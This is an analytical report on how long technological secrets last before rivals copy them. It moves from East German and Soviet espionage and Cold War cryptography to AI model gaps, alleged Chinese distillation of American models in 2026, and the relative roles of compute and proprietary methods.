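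The result can be roughly converted into years for comparison with the weapons cases. East German productivity rose by an average of 4.6% every three years. At that rate, two decades of spying produced gains equal to about four years of growth on the 2017 estimate and about nine on the 2020 estimate. These figures don't measure how much time spying saved on any particular technology, because productivity covers everything from textiles to power stations.

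Theft had a limited effect in electronics, a fast-moving field. East Germany spied on this industry more than any other but still fell further behind. West German productivity in electronics was 4.8 times East German productivity in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 simulation estimates that the ratio would have been 6.6 without the spying.

### Whether the spying caused the gains

The Stasi may have chosen its targets according to how industries were expected to perform. Spying would then look more useful than it was if the Stasi favored industries that were about to catch up anyway, and less useful if it favored those where East Germany was falling behind. A burst of West German invention could also hide some of the benefit, because it would give spies more to steal while widening the gap between the two countries.

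Glitz and Meyersson tried two ways around this problem. The first used only the part of the information flow that they could predict from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before it could know what would happen later. The second used productive informants who stopped reporting. Many probably stopped because they lost their jobs, retired or feared arrest, reasons that had little to do with their industry's prospects. The estimated effect of each item was about a third larger with the first method than in the basic comparison, and about two and a half times as large with the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

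They also checked whether the Stasi's reports predicted changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other countries, none of which had received the reports. They found no significant link for 17 of the countries. The link for Luxembourg was weak and in the opposite direction, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 18. Nearly all of the effect on the gap between West and East Germany came from faster growth in the East.

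These checks make it fairly likely that the spying raised East German productivity, but the size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the data cover only 16 industries. West German police may also have hunted spies hardest in industries that were advancing quickly, which would exaggerate the result based on lost informants.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few reports. From 1980, Stasi staff graded much of the material they received, and they rated only 2.8% of the graded items very valuable. Those items each had by far the largest measured effect. Below the top grade, the ratings were not reliable, because items marked low in value appeared to help more than those marked average or valuable.

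The industries already close to the West German level gained most. Where East Germany lagged most, the measured effect of each item was too small to distinguish from zero, and where it lagged least, the effect was about twelve times as large. The likely explanation is absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who nearly matched their Western counterparts could use what they were given. Soviet physicists could likewise use the stolen bomb reports because they had already done much of the theory.

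### Spying in place of research

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The same extra 1.4 items per million euros of output were associated with about 0.16 fewer East German applications per million euros, roughly half the average. West German patenting did not change. East German industry seems to have partly replaced its own research with stolen results. In the 2017 simulation, extra domestic research would have offset about a quarter of the productivity lost by giving up spying.

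Research may have fallen less than patenting did, though, because engineers who spend two years adapting a stolen design may work hard and learn a lot without producing anything they can patent.

East Germany's well-documented attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip depended on spies. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena formally ordered documents and samples of the chip from the Stasi. Its agents delivered manufacturing information and a sample in May and June 1988, and more of the technology that September. Earlier spying had worked better, and by 1970 East German engineers had reverse-engineered the IBM 360, a leading mainframe computer. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, in an article carried by OODA Loop, describes the memory chip as the point where industrial espionage reached its limits.

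Macrakis considers East Germany's scientific espionage a failure because secrecy got in the way of the open exchange that research needs, while Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because productivity rose. They disagree mostly about what counts as success. Meyersson himself said in the same article that espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader".

### What Washington thought Moscow had saved

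The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) is the best-known official Western account of such theft. It names no author, but the CIA evidently wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), the agency's deputy director for intelligence told recipients they might find the report's style familiar.

According to this assessment, the Soviet commission in charge of weapons development collected more than 30,000 pieces of Western hardware and 400,000 documents from 1976 to 1980. Its ministries reported that these had saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter reportedly saved five years and 35 million roubles. More generally, projects in early research could save up to five years, and more advanced projects up to two.

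The reported savings look less impressive given that the commission budgeted about half a billion roubles a year, or 2.5 billion over five years, to buy Western hardware and documents. It probably spent much less, because it met only about a third of its requests each year. The savings also leave out factories and equipment. Even so, these figures cannot show that the programme paid for itself.

The assessment also concluded that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to bring new weapons into service. This is consistent with years saved in research if designers used that time to attempt something better. A Soviet fighter would then enter service no sooner, but its radar would be closer to the American one, so the copying lag for the radar would be shorter.

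The CIA saw little prospect that the Soviet Union could rely less on Western technology in the 1980s or 1990s without falling further behind. It blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation. It thought Soviet basic science was sound, but that the country was weak at turning advanced devices into something factories could make in quantity. Microchips were the clearest example. Soviet engineers had copied an Intel processor so closely that they kept its part number, but the CIA expected newer chips, with hundreds of thousands of connections and difficult production steps, to take much longer to copy, so the gap would widen. East Germany would soon have the same trouble with its memory chip.

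### Two kinds of estimate

The American figures for savings came from Soviet ministries' own reports. The assessment acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings but judged these figures conservative, noting that they probably left out capital costs and counted a yearly saving only in the year of the acquisition. The managers could still have exaggerated the savings they did count. Nobody compared projects that had received Western documents with similar projects that had not. Such a comparison would have been hard, since virtually every Soviet military research project was said to have benefited.

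The Pentagon also wanted the assessment to persuade defence contractors and foreign governments to guard their technology better, and gave them thousands of copies. That may have given it a reason to exaggerate the problem, but a secret intelligence estimate numbered for 1983, which appears in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, had already called Western technology a major factor in Soviet military advances and said it saved the Soviets a good deal of money.

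Glitz and Meyersson compared industries that received more stolen information with industries that received less, so their result accounts for stolen reports that nobody used and research that never happened. Their estimate has a margin of error, and other economists can criticise the method. Because it is an average, it cannot show what any single theft, such as that of the F-18 documents, was worth. An intelligence agency can describe a single theft in detail, but it has to rely on someone's claim about what would have happened without it.

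Intelligence services sometimes give lower estimates than economists do. The Stasi estimated the yearly benefit of its industrial espionage at about 300 million East German marks in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion by the end of the 1980s. Glitz and Meyersson estimated the benefit for 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks. The Stasi may have counted only the savings that companies reported to it, while the economists' figure includes any effect on output.

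*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report that relied heavily on the East German study and put the European Union's losses from cybertheft at up to €60 billion in growth and 289,000 jobs. The study is weak support for such estimates because Glitz and Meyersson measured what East Germany gained, and they found no significant effect on productivity growth in West Germany. The two Germanies hardly competed in the same markets, so a company today whose stolen design helps a direct competitor could lose far more than West German companies did, but the East German data can't be used to estimate how much more.

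### Firms and governments side by side

The surveys, the Stasi files and the weapons histories all show that rivals get information sooner than they become able to use it. The firms Mansfield surveyed learned how a rival's product worked within about a year, but making their own took 70% as long as the original had taken. East Germany's weakest industries gained almost nothing measurable from stolen reports, and the Soviet Union had a description of the plutonium bomb four years before it tested one.

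They agree much less on how long copying takes. The table compares how long the copier took with how long the original developer took. For the weapons, it counts from when each government made a serious commitment, except for the fighters, where it counts from the start of the project. These dates come from earlier sections.

| Copier | What it copied | Copier's time as a share of the original's |
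|---|---|---|
| American firms, on average | 48 products | 70% |
| China | Hydrogen bomb | About 70% |
| France | Hydrogen bomb | About 70% |
| China | Stealth fighter | About 95% |
| Soviet Union | Atomic bomb | About 140% |
| Britain | Atomic bomb | About 200% |
| Soviet Union | Two-stage hydrogen bomb | About 210% |

One reason for the difference is that many of Mansfield's copiers were probably established companies in the same industry, which already had suitable laboratories and factories. The Soviet Union and Britain had to build a nuclear industry before they could build an atomic bomb. China and France already had one when they committed to the hydrogen bomb, and their times match those of the firms, partly because the table leaves out the years of preliminary work both countries had done.

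The Soviet hydrogen bomb does not fit this explanation, since the Soviet Union had a nuclear industry by 1950 but no workable design. American firms could usually take apart the product they were copying.

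## Secret algorithms: how long they lasted in cryptography and in AI

Some secret technologies, such as a new cipher or a way of breaking one, are only ideas. A rival who thinks of one can use it almost at once, whereas bombs, engines and aircraft had to be built as well as designed. Two such secret ideas from the 1970s lasted very different lengths of time, although in both cases outsiders did not know that anyone had the idea.

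### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote *The Story of Non-Secret Encryption* in 1987, and GCHQ released it ten years later. It describes how he came to the idea. Like his colleagues, he had thought it obvious that secrecy needs a shared key. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting speech on a telephone line. The listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so the speaker needs no secret. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in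 principle. He reported this inside GCHQ in January 1970.

Ellis had shown that a method could exist but had not found a practical one, and his colleagues failed to find one for almost four years. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ that autumn, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. He used the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In 1974 his friend Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear. Williamson put off writing it up until August 1976 because he had come to doubt that the whole approach was secure.

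By then outsiders had the idea too. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a version for a class project in the autumn of 1974, but his teacher did not see the point of it. Whitfield Diffie thought of public keys in the spring of 1975. He and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in November 1976, along with the same kind of key agreement that Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT took up the problem and found essentially Cocks's method in April 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its own work until December 1997.

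The MIT group found a workable method about five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper, while GCHQ took nearly four years after Ellis's proof. Both groups knew that someone had posed the problem seriously, but any mathematician could read the paper, whereas GCHQ could ask only its own staff. Since Cocks solved the problem in a single evening, GCHQ probably spent most of the four years waiting for the right person to hear about it.

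### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. At its centre are eight tables of numbers that scramble the message. The tables were public, but IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, did not explain how the designers had chosen them.

The designers of DES were guarding against an attack that nobody had published. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, wrote in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that the IBM team knew of the attack in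 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

Eli Biham and Shamir, one of the three MIT inventors, published the attack in August 1990. Their best version against the full DES, from 1992, needed about 140 trillion chosen messages encrypted under one key, so the tables had protected the cipher as intended. They also found that small changes to the tables made DES much weaker.

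So outsiders had an example to study for 15 years. Critics noticed early on that the tables were not random and suspected the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. They had found a real sign of a secret but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as German air force officers did when they saw the masts of the British radar stations.

| Secret | First holder | First known outsider | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
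| The idea of public keys | Ellis, by January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Nearly 5 years |
| Encryption based on prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement in the open | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, August 1990 | About 16 years |

The last figure could be too long, because Biham and Shamir had the attack some time before they published it, or too short, because the NSA may have had it before IBM did. American officials have also hinted that the NSA thought of public keys in the 1960s, though nobody has released a document that proves it. If it did, the lags in the first three rows are too short.

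### Why the attack stayed secret longer

Public-key encryption solved a problem that many people were beginning to think about. Companies were connecting their computers, and strangers on a network have no chance to exchange secret keys in advance. Merkle and Diffie came to the problem independently within about six months of each other, which suggests that someone else would soon have found it if they hadn't.

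Few academics were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s, and those who did mostly studied DES, the cipher on which differential attacks worked worst. A researcher who had the right idea in 1980 and tried it on DES could easily have dropped it. Weaker ciphers appeared later, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987. Differential attacks broke its early form with only a handful of chosen messages.

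IBM's secret lasted longer than GCHQ's, even though it was in banks' encryption equipment all over the world and GCHQ hardly used public keys, so how widely a secret was used doesn't explain the difference. Two cases are too few to tell how much was due to the number of people looking, the choice of target or luck. The sample is also biased, since historians know about these secrets only because the holders eventually revealed them. The table would not include an algorithm that an agency found in 1974 and nobody has rediscovered.

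### GPT-3 and the first reasoning model

An *algorithmic secret* in AI is as easy to carry as a cipher, but a rival needs many expensive chips to use it. In the first well-studied case, OpenAI published a paper in May 2020 that described the design of its language model GPT-3 in some detail, but it did not release the trained model. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Google's sister company DeepMind finished training a comparable model, Gopher, about seven months later. Meta's deliberate replica, which researchers could download, took 23 months. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was paying for the computing, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train such large models. These lags are weak evidence about how long secrets last, because OpenAI had published most of the method. Publication dates can also make copying look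 slower than it was, since DeepMind did not announce Gopher until a year after training it.

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, the first *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates the first versions to 12 September 2024. OpenAI said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also published graphs showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. It hid the intermediate steps from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore knew that the method worked and roughly what it was, but didn't have the details needed to reproduce it.

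The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months and eight days later, with a paper explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November, and Alibaba and Google had also released reasoning models by the end of 2024.

R1 had caught up with o1-mini but not with the full o1, according to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The index puts o1-mini at about 137, R1 at 139 and the full o1, which Epoch dates to December 2024, at 143. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 came within about a point of the full o1, a lag of a little over five months.

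Four months is shorter than almost any lag in the weapons record, but DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning technique it later used for R1 in February 2024, before OpenAI showed that the approach worked. OpenAI had also probably had a working version for some time before it showed one. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an internal OpenAI project called Q* could solve school mathematics problems, and later described it as the forerunner of OpenAI's reasoning work. R1 came out 14 months after the first Reuters report. The copying lag may therefore be three times as long if it is measured from OpenAI's first working version instead of the demonstration, though nobody outside OpenAI can date that version.

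### Measured gaps in 2026

Most of the recent estimates compare test scores. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are convenient for measuring how far followers lag, because closed models from American companies have held the lead. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 study. Another Epoch AI comparison, covering 2023 to the end of 2025, found that Chinese models, open or not, trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

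The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests in five subjects, including two that were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and GLM-5.2 was out by the following June, which puts GLM-5.2 roughly half a year behind.

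Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, narrowed the gap with US AI companies in July 2026 with Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a ranking in which only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed higher. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks Kimi K3 overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

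| Follower | Leader | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open models | Closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading American models | 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 5 points, or about 4 months |

These figures are imprecise. Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months corresponds to an average gap of eight points, but at 14 points a year, eight points would take seven months. The estimate evidently depends on how one decides that a follower has caught up. In the table behind their study, Epoch AI gives Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, of April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159. That range extends from just below the score of GPT-5, of August 2025, to just above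 that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The gaps between models are probably more certain than the individual scores, because the ranges of most recent models extend upwards by similar amounts, as they would if the models shared a source of error.

The gap also depends on the task, so a model can be four months behind on a general index and much further behind on the skill that a government cares about most. The Decoder reports that in hacking tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In another test, American models fully exploited 20 of 41 software flaws and Kimi K3 exploited none.

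All of these comparisons measure the lag from release dates. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, points out that Anthropic was already using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Chinese firms tend to release a model within weeks of finishing it. The commenter thought that this alone raised the true gap from under two months to about six. That figure is a guess, but the direction is right, because release dates understate the lag if leaders hold their models back longer than followers do.

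### Why a gap in scores is not the life of a secret

A gap in scores is weak evidence of how long a secret lasts, as an invented example shows. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year. One rival has the same chips but does not know a secret method that halves the computing power needed for training. It therefore has half the leader's effective compute, a level the leader reached log 2 / log 10 = 0.3 years earlier. The rival stays about three and a half months behind whether the secret lasts one year or ten. A second rival that knows every secret but has only a fifth of the leader's chips is more than eight months behind.

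A steady gap in scores therefore reflects both the value of a secret and the difference in computing power. Measuring how long the secret lasted requires knowing when the rival began using the same method, which companies seldom disclose. The case of R1 is unusually clear because DeepSeek explained how it trained the model. A rival that publishes nothing could have found the leader's method years ago, or could have reached the same score with a different one. Mansfield's surveys avoided this problem by asking firms when rivals had learned how a product worked.

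A follower can also catch up without discovering the method, through *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. When a rival does it, the leader's model serves as a specimen, much as the Nene engine did for Soviet engineers. The rival can learn from the answers what the model can do and, if it can extract them, the steps of its reasoning. It doesn't learn how the leader trained the model, so the method stays secret but loses much of its value.

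### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

American companies and officials had been complaining about distillation for months before the security services published their own account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending more than 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had sent nearly 29 million more through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified.

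A White House memo in April 2026 accused foreign firms, mainly Chinese ones, of stealing American AI secrets. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo described models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But it also acknowledged that the copies do not reach the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

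On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work.

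Much of the advisory describes how the firms allegedly got access. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them, used resellers that hide customers' identities, and got around the ban on Chinese users through a grey market of relays known as transfer stations. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another. The agencies advised American companies to watch for such patterns and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their models' answers subtly so that the copy learns less. According to the advisory, the Chinese firms already check for such tampering, much as Khariton's team checked Fuchs's bomb design.

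For each firm, the agencies list American models and the skills the firm took from them. In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they do not explain how investigators traced the material into a particular Chinese model. In July, some researchers responded to an earlier version of the charge by pointing to the lack of evidence and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, SCMP).

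The dates in the DeepSeek entry also conflict. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, the general model on which it built R1. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1's first release. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 29 September 2025, after that period ended and four months after DeepSeek updated R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept releasing until December 2025, but then the period they give is wrong.

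The advisory lists GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time and could have improved V3, but neither is a reasoning model. It does not list o1, so it gives no reason to think that DeepSeek matched o1 in four months by distilling it.

Moonshot is accused of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A White House official had already made this accusation in July. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had come out only 15 days before Kimi K3 and joked that training a leading model in that time would be a world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Fifteen days is too short to train a model of that size from the beginning, but it might be long enough for the last stage of training, when developers refine a nearly finished model on a relatively small set of good examples. Xia's reply therefore rules out only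 the strongest version of the accusation, that Moonshot used Fable 5's data throughout Kimi K3's training.

A small set of examples can matter a lot at that stage. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of its February total. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in V3's basic training, but according to DeepSeek's paper on R1, one refining stage used only about 800,000 examples. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much a firm gained.

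None of the six firms immediately responded to the advisory, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Before the advisory, DeepSeek had said that V3's data came from crawling the web and that it had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to the small news site The Slop News. That statement does not cover text generated by Claude, or the later training that turned V3 into R1.

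China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also accused Washington of using state power to back the companies' restrictive user agreements. The ministry had taken a similar position on Kimi K3 in the summer. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was common in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the denial is harder to believe if the practice is common.

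Large-scale distillation probably took place, given the detail in Anthropic's complaints and the number of companies and agencies making similar ones. How much time it saved is unclear. The agencies write that it made development "significantly shorter" and cheaper, but their summary gives no figures, whereas the Soviet ministries that reported savings from stolen Western documents gave theirs in years and roubles. SCSP, which supports stronger countermeasures, accepts that test scores cannot show how much of Chinese firms' progress came from distillation and how much from their own work.

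### What courts have established

Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of use, which is different from stealing a trade secret. Courts have established only a few thefts of AI trade secrets, and the main ones did not involve methods for training language models.

The most important case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies and founding one of his own. He copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, then uploaded the notes as PDFs to a personal account. The material described Google's AI chips, the systems that contain them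 and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so it was more like the plans of the Hanford plant than an algorithmic secret.

Two earlier cases, both involving self-driving cars, ended in guilty pleas. Anthony Levandowski, who helped found Google's project, admitted in 2020 to taking an internal document that tracked its progress. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, admitted in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from Apple's car project before leaving to join a Chinese firm. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI over the alleged theft of secrets about its Grok models, which the complaints alone do not prove.

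These convictions do not show that the theft helped any rival build something sooner. They are also a poor guide to how often methods leak. Ding left copies of documents that prosecutors could show to a jury, but an engineer who takes a method to a new job from memory leaves no such trace and often breaks no enforceable law.

### Methods or computing power

How much a leak could help depends on how much of the leaders' advantage comes from secret methods. Mertens and colleagues tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They estimated how test scores rise with the computing power used in training, allowing for the field's progress over time and for lasting differences between developers. They attributed any performance beyond what computing power and the date would predict to the developer's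 own efficiency, or "secret sauce".

They found that greater computing power explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance among frontier models. Proprietary methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some companies could reach a given score with far less computing power than others. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of more than 40 between two models from the same firm. This casts some doubt on the idea of a company-wide secret, because a firm that had one would presumably use it in all its models.

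The result is a reason to doubt that a few stolen tricks would let a poor rival catch up with a rich one. But it probably understates the role of secrets, because a method that stays secret for six months before everybody finds it would show up mostly as general progress and not as one company's advantage. Leading companies also rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Epoch's table marks its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as speculative, and it has none for most of the closed models released since.

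Those rough estimates include some exceptions to the rule that more computing power produces better models. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computing power as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. Half a year after Grok 4, in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with less than a fiftieth of the computing power. Better methods must explain part of this, whether Moonshot invented them, read about them or hired people who knew them. Distillation could also explain part of it, because the student model's total excludes the computing used to create the teacher model. The agencies made this point about DeepSeek when they called its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

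*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to compare the effects of spending and better methods. In the model, everyone benefits equally from better algorithms and cheaper chips, but only the leader increases its spending every year, so its effective compute grows faster. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, the follower's score eventually converges with the leader's because both approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task an AI model can complete, the leader keeps an advantage unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

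The model treats algorithmic progress as shared, so secrets play no part in it. But the proof holds for any two rates of growth, so it would still apply if the leader hid its methods and the follower improved more slowly as a result. Scores on a limited test would still converge, while the lag in years grew. For example, if both start at the same level and effective compute grows tenfold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower, the follower reaches the leader's first-year level 1.1 years late and its third-year level 3.3 years late. The measured lags have not lengthened like that. Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months, so the followers' effective compute has probably grown about as fast as the leaders'.

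Neither study can fully separate the effect of methods from that of computing power, because companies need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. A company with five times as many chips can test five times as many ideas. Some of what Mertens and colleagues attribute to computing power may therefore come from secrets that only a company with that much computing power could have found.

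## How far the historical lags predict the life of AI secrets

Historical copying lags range from a few months for a radar valve to more than thirty years for a stealth fighter. To predict how long an AI company can keep an algorithmic secret, a forecaster has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases that resemble it. The historical cases have several faults as a reference class, and these don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

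### Which secrets enter the record

Historians mostly write about technologies that great powers competed over. Rivals try hardest to copy these, so the famous cases probably have shorter lags than ordinary secrets. The cases are also less varied than they look, because four of the best-documented ones come from one unusually determined government. The Soviet Union copied the B-29, the Nene engine, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb within about ten years of the Second World War.

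Averaging the known lags understates how long secrets last, because a secret that nobody has copied has no lag to record. Suppose ten laboratories each find a secret method in the same year. Rivals copy four of the methods, after two, three, four and five years, and the other six are still secret after ten. The known lags average three and a half years, although most of the methods lasted more than ten. Mansfield's survey of firms dealt with this by asking innovators to estimate the lag for products that nobody had copied yet. But intelligence agencies and AI companies have no reason to publish a list of the secrets their rivals never found.

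Undetected theft biases the record the other way. When a spy isn't caught, the secret seems to have lasted longer than it did, or the copy looks like independent rediscovery. Congress's 1951 report on atomic espionage left out John Cairncross, whose information had reached Moscow ten years earlier. Nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

Rivals also differed in how much they wanted a technology and how much they could spend on it. France tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb almost 16 years after the United States did, but only about two years after its government began to support the work. AI developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are already trying as hard as they can, so lags that include years when a rival had little interest are a poor guide to how long these companies will take to copy a secret.

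The lags are much shorter for rivals that were already trying, had a suitable industry and knew that the technology worked. Germany copied the magnetron in under 11 months, the Soviet Union copied the Nene in at most 12, and China and France each took about two years to develop the hydrogen bomb. By contrast, outsiders took between about two and 16 years to find the secret ideas in cryptography, which they did not know anyone had. The cases are few, but they suggest that how long an AI method stays secret depends heavily on whether rivals have seen it work.

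Ord asks readers to treat the history of the bomb as a rough guide from a similar but different case. He points out that companies may develop the next such technology, without a world war to drive them.

### Three technologies and four variables

In 2017 Mark Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer, tried to work out how long a technological advantage lasts by comparing early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth on four variables. The first was the political context, such as whether the world had two great powers or several. The second was a country's science, industry and resources. The third was how well the country kept the technology secret. The fourth, which he called systemic integration, was how well it fitted the technology into a strategy, as Dowding did when he linked radar to fighter control rooms.

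Brow ranked integration first and an unstable political context second. He put science and industry lower because a country without them is not a serious competitor. He also ranked security low, concluding that it can provide "only a slightly increased duration". A capable rival will spy before the demonstration and try to copy or counter the technology afterwards. He expected advantages to be short when two great powers watch each other closely, and to last longest when one power dominates and nobody else can match it.

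His own cases fit poorly with the low ranking of security. He credits secrecy with protecting the American lead in stealth until the Gulf War, 13 years after the first flight. He also writes that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union at least two years' notice of the plutonium bomb. If spying cut the Soviet lag from six years to four, perfect secrecy would have made it 50% longer, which is more than a slight increase.

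Three cases are too few to rank four variables, especially when the cases differ in almost every respect. Brow also chose stealth mainly because its advantage had lasted so long, so stealth is a poor guide to how long advantages usually last. He measured how long a country stayed ahead, which is different from how long rivals took to copy its technology. Air defences can erode the value of a stealth aircraft that nobody has copied, and distillation can do the same to a secret training method.

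Brow suggested that his conclusions might change for cyber weapons, because the requirements for large investments in science and industry "tend to fade away". This applies only partly to AI, because a rival still needs a large number of chips.

### What people have predicted

Ord expects that even if an AI group raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that research on safety and control cannot wait until the most powerful systems are nearly ready, because the leader would have almost no time to spare.

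Ord does not show how he got this range, but his dates for the wartime leaks allow a rough check. The British finished the MAUD report in July 1941, and Cairncross passed a summary to the Soviets that September, which matches the lower end of two months. British scientists worked out the theory of the plutonium bomb in early 1941, and the Soviets learned of it in March 1943, which matches the upper end of two years. But American scientists had worked it out in May 1940, so the lag from the first discovery was almost three years, longer than Ord's range.

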